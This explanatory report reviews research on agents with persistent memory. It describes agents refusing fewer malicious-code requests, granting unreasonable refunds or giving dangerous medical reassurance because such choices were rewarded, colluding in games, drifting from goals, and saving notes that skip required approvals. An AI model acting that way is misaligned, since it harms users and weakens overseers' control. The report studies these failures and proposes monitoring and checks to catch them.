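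SEAgent trains on computer tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, it followed an instruction to put a frightening image into an ordinary video, which it had previously refused to do. It completed more unsafe tasks than before, which could partly reflect better computer skills. But its unsafe intentions, which a judge model scored separately, also increased in most categories.

The memory result is the most relevant to agents with frozen weights. SE-Agent worked on 50 bug-fixing problems and stored the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious code, compared with 159 without them. However, the prompt with memory also included an instruction to draw on previous successful software tasks, and it placed the request after a long block of coding advice. Shao and colleagues didn't test the same prompt with unrelated text of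 equal length, so it's unclear how much of the drop in refusals came from the experience itself.

AFlow may have reduced refusals without changing the model's behaviour. It searched for the workflow that worked best on programming problems and chose one that generates three answers and selects one of them. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the selection step picked the more detailed and more harmful answer. If the model refuses a request 36.3 percent of the time, three independent attempts would all be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6 percent. Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking workflow alone could remove most refusals.

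In the tool experiment, agents built on each of eight models did 25 pairs of similar tasks. They could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. On average, agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, and in about half of those cases the stored tool had a security flaw. The experiment had no run in which agents wrote new code for the second task, so we can't tell whether reuse made things worse. But one example shows a danger specific to reuse. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

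### When feedback rewards the wrong choice

An agent can also learn bad conduct from experience if that conduct succeeded. Shao and colleagues gave seven strong models a set of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with a record of which actions had succeeded. On average, the agents made an inappropriate choice in 71.8 percent of the test cases. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had received good ratings before.

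They report that the same models made no inappropriate choices without memory, but the test exaggerates the contrast. The judge model had to decide whether the agent's memory had led it to an inappropriate decision, so it could hardly answer yes about an agent with no memory. The incentive was also blatant, because the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and the agent could see each action's success rate.

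In a longer experiment, an agent built up its own history over 100 customer-service conversations. Its conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds led to high ratings. This is good evidence that one experience can change later choices, though it comes from a single run with ten test questions at each checkpoint. The source of the ratings is also unclear. Under the published prompt, the simulated customer gives high scores only to a salesperson who lies about a drone, but that prompt may belong to a different version of the test.

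Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, study how such rewards build up. The agent's weights stay fixed. After each round, the harness adds the agent's decision d and its reward R to the history H, and the whole history goes into the next prompt:

Hᵣ = Hᵣ₋₁ ∪ {(dᵣ, Rᵣ)}

This is full-context learning, with the history as the persistent state. Han and colleagues argue that rewarded deviations in this history gradually outweigh the agent's trained behaviour, until it switches to a new habit.

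In the first test, an agent solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. It lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning alone, and a correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agent worked through more and more easy problems, where it usually didn't need the tool, and then attempted hard ones. Two of the models had extra training to encourage tool use, either from pairs of good and bad answers (DPO) or from rewards (GRPO). The table shows results on the hard problems in percent.

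| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

The two models with extra training lost the most accuracy. But the agents were allowed to skip the tool, and doing so was often sensible. Because the tool costs 0.5 units more, it is worth using on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points, compared with 10 on a hard problem. The agents learned to skip the tool, which suited easy problems, and also skipped it on hard problems where they should have used it. This is a failure to generalise, and calling it a loss of alignment overstates it.

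The second test comes closer to rule-breaking. Eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, but if too few did, it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that refused kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, 76.8 percent of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO. Each percentage is consistent with 56 decisions, from seven games with eight agents. Collusion then spread as the agents saw it succeed. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

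When six or eight colluders were needed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero by the third round. The histories in both versions cover the same number of rounds, so the opposite trends must come from what the agents experienced, not from the length of the histories. The agents were responding reasonably to the payoffs, though, because colluding has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of reaching the threshold is above one half. In the published example, the "collusion" was sharing information, which people might well want agents to do.

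In the third test, groups of agents bargained over a number, with some told to push it up and others down. The DPO-trained agents kept to their roles through all six rounds, although Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods give limited protection. The untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly strayed from their roles. Even proposing no change counted as a violation, so some violations were ordinary concessions to a majority.

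Real users can give biased feedback too. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models over three rounds of related questions. Each agent started with a memory that mixed sound advice with misleading entries. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. By the third round, the average share of unsafe answers on advice questions was 85.5 percent with this feedback and 75.2 percent without it. On tasks that used tools, the share was 90.1 percent with the feedback and 84.3 percent without it.

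The misleading entries had much less consistent effects. On the advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67 percent of the time with the mixed memory and 27 percent with no memory in the first round. On the tool tasks, the two models that Xie and colleagues also ran without memory did about equally badly with and without it. Even with no memory, their rate of unsafe actions rose by about 11 percentage points over the three rounds, so the later tasks were probably harder. Without the no-memory runs, the rise would have looked like behavioural drift.

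Biased feedback is a particular problem for agents that store only their successes. In StreamBench, discarding wrong answers helped a lot, but the feedback there was accurate. If users give a thumbs-up to a quick fix that skips a safety check, the same filter would keep the quick fix and discard the careful answer.

### How stored errors copy themselves

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to imitate the past cases they retrieve, including the mistakes in them. If an agent stores a faulty run, it can repeat the fault in later tasks and may store those runs too. In tests with AgentDriver, an agent for driving tasks, the researchers compared storing the agent's own actions with storing correct ones in their place. Every method of adding memories did worse with the agent's own actions from early on. Performance also dropped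 quickly when the researchers added errors to the starting memory.

These experiments measure only whether the agent succeeds, but an agent could copy an unsafe procedure in the same way. The password experiment with OpenClaw relies on such copying, since the agent follows a workflow note that it wrote itself.

Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an error affects later behaviour, from reproduction, in which the error reappears in a newly written lesson. Suppose the Ibex agent saves a rule that small patches don't need approval, follows it for a month, and then writes new lessons from that month's work. Even if an engineer deletes the original rule, the logs still contain many unapproved patches, and the agent could infer the rule from them again. The engineer would have to trace and correct everything that came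 from the rule. Skills make this harder, because turning a transcript into a skill stores the same procedure in a second place.

### Experience or just a longer context?

An agent's behaviour can also change within a single long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions. They measured how far an agent's choices differed from a neutral baseline when it faced competing goals, or after it had pursued a different goal as a step towards its own. All the agents they tested drifted more in long runs that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure, but some drifted much less than others.

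Follow-up experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their context grows. After 200 steps on an intermediate goal, an agent's context holds 200 examples of pursuing it but only one instruction stating the real goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on this work and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. A harness that keeps the whole history from one job to the next could carry such a pattern into a new job, though Arike and colleagues studied only single runs.

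Clearing the context would remove goal drift of this kind, but a lesson saved in a notes file would remain. To separate the effects, a test should compare at least three versions of an agent on the same probes: one with an empty memory, one with its real experience, and one with the same amount of unrelated text. Al-Tawaha and colleagues vary the amount of text but not its subject, and Shao and colleagues' memory tests don't include the version with unrelated text. The collusion game is the best evidence that experience itself has an effect, because the amount of history was similar and only the outcomes differed. But its incentives were among the most artificial.

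### What reduces the risk?

The simplest remedy researchers tested was a sentence in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must make its own decisions. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the 99.4 percent without memory. In cases with misleading success rates, inappropriate choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, recovering most of the loss from its original 64 percent. A safety instruction in AFlow's selection step raised refusals only from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

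Xie and colleagues found that general safety instructions reduced unsafe answers on advice questions from 76 to 56 percent in the first round but had almost no effect on the tool tasks. They then gave agents a tool for correcting memories, along with web search for the advice questions. Unsafe answers fell to 38 percent on the advice questions and from 76 to 69 percent on the tool tasks. Because only the advice questions came with web search, some of their larger improvement may be due to looking up the right answer rather than correcting memories.

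Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught 97 percent of the violations caused by memory at the medical practice and 98 percent at the registrar. Its reported accuracy scores imply that only about half of its alarms at the medical practice were correct, and about 40 percent at the registrar. So many false alarms could be acceptable if an alarm makes the agent answer without memory, but not if a person has to check each one.

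Without a monitor, their short-term memory was safer than the others. But it favours recent material, so an agent that relied on it would lose much of the old knowledge that lifelong learning is supposed to preserve. Shao and colleagues also recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself and keeping earlier versions to return to, though they didn't test this.

### Do learning benchmarks score conduct?

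Most lifelong learning benchmarks, including Continual Learning Bench and Continual Learning Exam, score task success. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests memory over several sessions of software work, uses the share of tasks solved as its main score and records outdated, contradictory and harmful memories only to help explain that score. AgingBench comes closer to measuring safety, because Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their lifestyle assistants broke users' explicit rules.

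*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several safety benchmarks that follow a harmful memory from when an agent stores it to when the agent acts on it. They mostly test deliberate attacks. They also stop at different stages, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. One ends after a single cycle of storing and acting, so it can't show whether a repair also reaches later memories derived from the harmful one.

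Adding a conduct score to an existing benchmark needn't take much computation. Chen and colleagues could test each of the five frozen copies from their longest stream on the 160 malicious-code requests that Shao and colleagues used, which would add 800 attempts to the existing 8,000. These requests would show whether refusals had weakened, but not whether an agent would leak a patient record or skip an approval, so each stream would also need tests based on the rules of its own job.

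## What do these results say about agents already in use?

Companies already sell agents that carry experience from one job to the next. The main products store it as text outside the model, as do the agents in most of the benchmarks. But the products run for months, compared with a few hours in the benchmarks, and their operators publish little about how they change.

### What the products keep, and who can change it

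Companies build their own agents on Claude Managed Agents, a platform launched in April 2026. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory made of files, which the agent reads and edits with the same shell commands it uses for other work. Developers can edit or export the files, see which agent and session wrote each memory, restore an earlier version, and remove content from the history. They can also set permissions so that, for example, all of a company's agents can read one store of company rules but write only to a separate store for each customer.

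According to i-SCOOP, neither archiving nor deleting a store can be undone. Archiving makes it read-only and stops new sessions from using it, and deleting it removes every earlier version too. An operator who deletes a store after an incident therefore also destroys the record of what the agent had learned.

In May 2026 Anthropic added an offline review called dreaming to Claude Managed Agents. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that the process reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers decide how often it runs and whether its changes take effect automatically or need their approval.

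Ordinary users have simpler controls. Since a 2026 update, Claude's chats have shared one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for computer tasks. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that users can view what Claude remembers by topic, edit or delete it, or switch the feature off. Memory is on by default, but Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the user allows it. Users can correct a false memory only if they notice it.

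OpenAI's ChatGPT also reviews past chats in the background. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes the version released in June 2026 as a single memory state that the system keeps rewriting, whereas Anthropic's dreaming produces a separate copy. A separate copy makes it easier to compare the memory before and after a review. Digital Applied's *Agent Memory in 2026* (2026) lists Memory Bank as Google's comparable product.

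### Two games of Pokémon

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, covers several experiments besides the run on Continual Learning Bench's database stream. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Qubit, describe them in detail. All the results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

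In one experiment, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red and could keep notes in a folder. Players win badges by beating gym leaders, and the number of badges shows their progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5, a model from June 2026, had written ten files and won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, often with a separate file for each battle, item and character. Its notes came to almost a million characters, compared with about 43,000 for Fable 5. Sonnet 3.7's notes also kept going out of date as the game progressed, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out what the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and recorded plans, routes and rules it had worked out.

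Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that this comparison covers one game per model, described by the developer. The models also differ in much more than their notes, and Fable 5 would probably have won more badges even without a notes folder. The 17 wasted steps show that bad notes slowed Sonnet 3.7 down, but not how much of the gap between the models they explain. Giving Sonnet 3.7 a folder written by Fable 5 would be a better test.

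Some of Fable 5's notes may have been wrong too. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three failures. The success could easily have been luck, and the saved rule would look the same either way.

### One false note

The other game experiment shows more directly how a note can do harm. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance are a building called the Pokémon Center and a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude wrongly noted that the Center was on the eastern side, so when it left the building, it recorded the mountain as crossed, walked on and fell off the ledge.

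Claude's navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had gone too far west. It fell back to the earlier road three times, then went back to the previous city. It never reached Cerulean City, which is beyond the mountain.

Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes folder. Claude compared its notes with the session transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

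This comparison is fairer than the one between the two models because both runs used the same model and the same starting notes. But it's a single case, chosen because it contained a serious mistake. Dreaming could also damage a correct folder, and testing for that would take many folders, with and without errors. A run that only deleted the note would also help, since Claude might have found the cave again just by looking.

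Dreaming could correct this note because the transcript contradicted it. It would help less with a note that was true when Claude wrote it. In the database stream of Continual Learning Bench, an old transcript would show prices in the old column, because they were there at the time. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the transcripts would show that granting refunds earned high ratings. Comparing notes with transcripts catches notes that misread the transcripts, but not notes that are out of date or that reflect bad incentives.

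### A wiki made from company documents

Dreaming can also build new reference material. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files (roughly 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running Opus 5 explored the files over 128 sessions and wrote a wiki of linked pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the sources. Anthropic also wrote 25 questions about the files, with a list of criteria for grading each answer.

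When Claude could consult only the wiki, it met 13 percent of the criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48 percent after all 128. With search alone, it met 53 percent of the criteria. With both search and the full wiki, it met 61 percent and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone.

The wiki added eight points to search, which equals full marks on two of the 25 questions, so a different set of 25 could give a noticeably different result. The tokens saved also have to offset those used to write the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens, that would have taken 6,400 questions. A company whose staff search its files all day might reach that number in a few months, but a small team could take years.

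The wiki's value depended on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87 percent with a wiki and 73 percent with search. In another legal task, where search could find most of the answers in a single file, the wiki gave no clear advantage. For one set of ten documents, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times as large as the documents, although a wiki is meant to be shorter than its sources.

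Several agents writing at once caused a different failure. In a task about a company acquisition, they all filled in one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. The legal brief covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders looked for. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote its instructions so that one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word. Coverage improved, but if the review drew on the same 57 facts, some of the improvement comes from fitting the wiki to the test.

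### How deployment differs from a benchmark

The streams in Continual Learning Bench are 12 to 120 tasks long. An agent that handles 50 jobs each working day passes 120 on its third day and reaches about 12,000 in a year. A year of notes can also exceed limits that a short stream never reaches. 机器之心 reports that Claude Code automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to the rest. An agent that adds two lines per session reaches 200 lines after 100 sessions, and then has to move details into other files and open them when they are relevant.

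**Feedback.** In the database stream, the agent learns the correct answer after every question. At work, most errors go unreported and some complaints are mistaken. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 100 wrong. Users report 20 of those errors and also complain about 3 percent of the 900 correct jobs, which makes 27 mistaken complaints. Only 20 of the 47 complaints are justified, so an agent that turned each one into a rule would save more false rules than true ones. Of the 953 jobs without a complaint, 80 are wrong. An agent that stored all 953 as successes would mix bad examples with good ones, which removed most of the benefit of memory for StreamBench's agents.

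**Users.** Most benchmark agents have one user or none, while a deployed agent may serve thousands of people from a shared memory. *O teu agente sonha?*, an opinion column in Diário de Notícias, describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a commercial exception for a rule and saves it in a shared store, after which other agents apply it to every customer. Giving each customer a separate store limits such a mistake to one customer, but it also stops corrections from being shared, so an agent with 200 customers may have to learn the same fact about the company's database 200 times. A store of company rules that only a person can change avoids both problems, but that person has to spend time maintaining it.

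The main task streams use the same underlying model throughout, but a company may replace its agent's model several times while keeping the agent's memory. Anthropic's database experiments suggest that this matters, because its models kept very different notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses, Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and Opus 5 mostly wrote rules together with the evidence for them. If a company upgraded from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5, the new model would start with Sonnet 4.6's unchecked guesses.

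Instructions about memory can go out of date in the same way. Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering less than half the time, and its score nearly doubled when a prompt told it to read its memory first and test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its memory nine times out of ten without being told to. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Anthropic now gives its newest models only brief guidance, so an operator who upgrades should probably retest the old instructions as well as the notes.

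There is some evidence that stored experience remains useful after a change of model. In SkillLearnBench, Sonnet 4.6 did about as well with skills written by Gemini 3.1 Pro as with its own. But those skills were short procedures for particular tasks, which are easier to pass on than a year of notes about a company and its customers.

### What companies report from the field

There is almost no public field evidence on whether deployed agents improve or drift. Most of it is customers' statements on vendors' pages. Anthropic reports that, with memory on Managed Agents, the Japanese company Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97 percent, cost by 27 percent and latency by 34 percent. Wisedocs reports that its document verification became 30 percent faster.

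Neither claim comes with a description of a control. Rakuten's 97 percent reduction is far beyond anything in the benchmarks, where the best agent in Continual Learning Bench closed about a quarter of its gap to the maximum. Rakuten's agents may have repeated the same few mistakes on very similar jobs, so that a handful of notes could remove most of them. The figure could also reflect changes made to the model or the prompts at the same time. Wisedocs built its whole pipeline on the platform, so its 30 percent improvement may not be due to memory alone. Vendors also choose which customers to quote, and they are unlikely to quote one whose agent got worse.

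Other evidence comes from tests that resemble deployment in some respects. Letta, which sells memory software for agents, tested how well models write, retrieve and follow memories, and found that they sometimes fail to follow a legitimate one. Letta likens this to earlier findings that models treated an unexplained standing instruction as an attack. Success rates on a task stream would reveal little of this failure. If suspicion does cause it, training that suspicion away could be dangerous, because models should be suspicious of instructions that attackers have planted.

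*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added entries to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. This fits AgingBench's finding that agents have trouble with facts that change many times. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or discarding it. These neglected topics matter more the longer an agent has been running.

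### What an operator could measure

An operator can test how memory affects a deployed agent by comparing it with a second agent that has the same model, tools and human-written instructions but an empty memory, like the stateless run in the benchmarks. The operator gives both agents the same random sample of real jobs. The second agent works in a copy of the environment and sends nothing to customers. Otherwise, both agents might book the same flight.

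The table gives invented success rates for such a pair.

| Month | Agent with memory | Wiped twin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| April | 0.72 | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| July | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Between January and April, both agents got worse by the same amount, so the jobs probably became harder and the memory stayed as useful as before. Between April and July, the agent in use looked stable but lost the benefit of its memory. Perhaps a model upgrade made the old notes unnecessary, or the notes went out of date. An operator who watched only the agent in use would have worried about the drop in April and missed the loss of the memory's benefit in July.

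At these success rates, detecting a gain of 0.08 takes about 230 jobs per agent if the difference has to be twice its standard error, or fewer if both agents do the same jobs. If an agent does 50 jobs a day and its twin repeats a tenth of them, reaching 230 takes about nine weeks. Somebody also has to judge the 460 results, which takes about 77 hours at ten minutes each. An operator with only a few jobs a week could not practically measure a gain this small.

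A twin can't show whether the agent has forgotten how to do older jobs that rarely come up now. To check this, the operator could keep a set of finished jobs with known answers, along with the files as they were at the time, and have the agent repeat them every month. The agent on the Ibex project, for example, could patch the old counter again. The test needs a read-only copy of the memory, and some jobs should have changed details in case the memory contains the original solution. With 40 jobs and three attempts at each, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would be just under twice its standard error even if all 120 attempts were independent. A monthly check of this size would catch a serious loss, but it would take several months to detect a slow one.

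Conduct needs its own checks, based on the rules of the job. The Ibex agent could be given a patch that looks too small to need the security architect's approval, or a request to put a password in a report. Repeating the checks with an empty memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their office assistants, would show whether a violation came from the agent's experience. Even an agent that passes 100 independent checks could still have a true violation rate as high as 3 percent, which would mean 30 violations a year if the situation came up 1,000 times.

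These checks are most useful before a model upgrade and after each round of dreaming. Because Anthropic's version leaves the old store intact, a developer can test both stores and keep the better one. Dreaming costs money, so the operator has to decide which notes to review. Qubit reports that Anthropic advises checking notes most often if they go out of date easily or the model uses them a lot.

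Saved versions also help operators find the cause of a failure. If an agent passed a check 64 versions ago and fails it now, the operator can test the version halfway between, then keep halving the range that contains the change. Six rounds are enough to find the version where the failure began, if the agent behaves consistently and the problem didn't come and go. If the agent is inconsistent, each round needs several attempts. The audit log then shows which session wrote the change, and the operator can look for other notes from that session.
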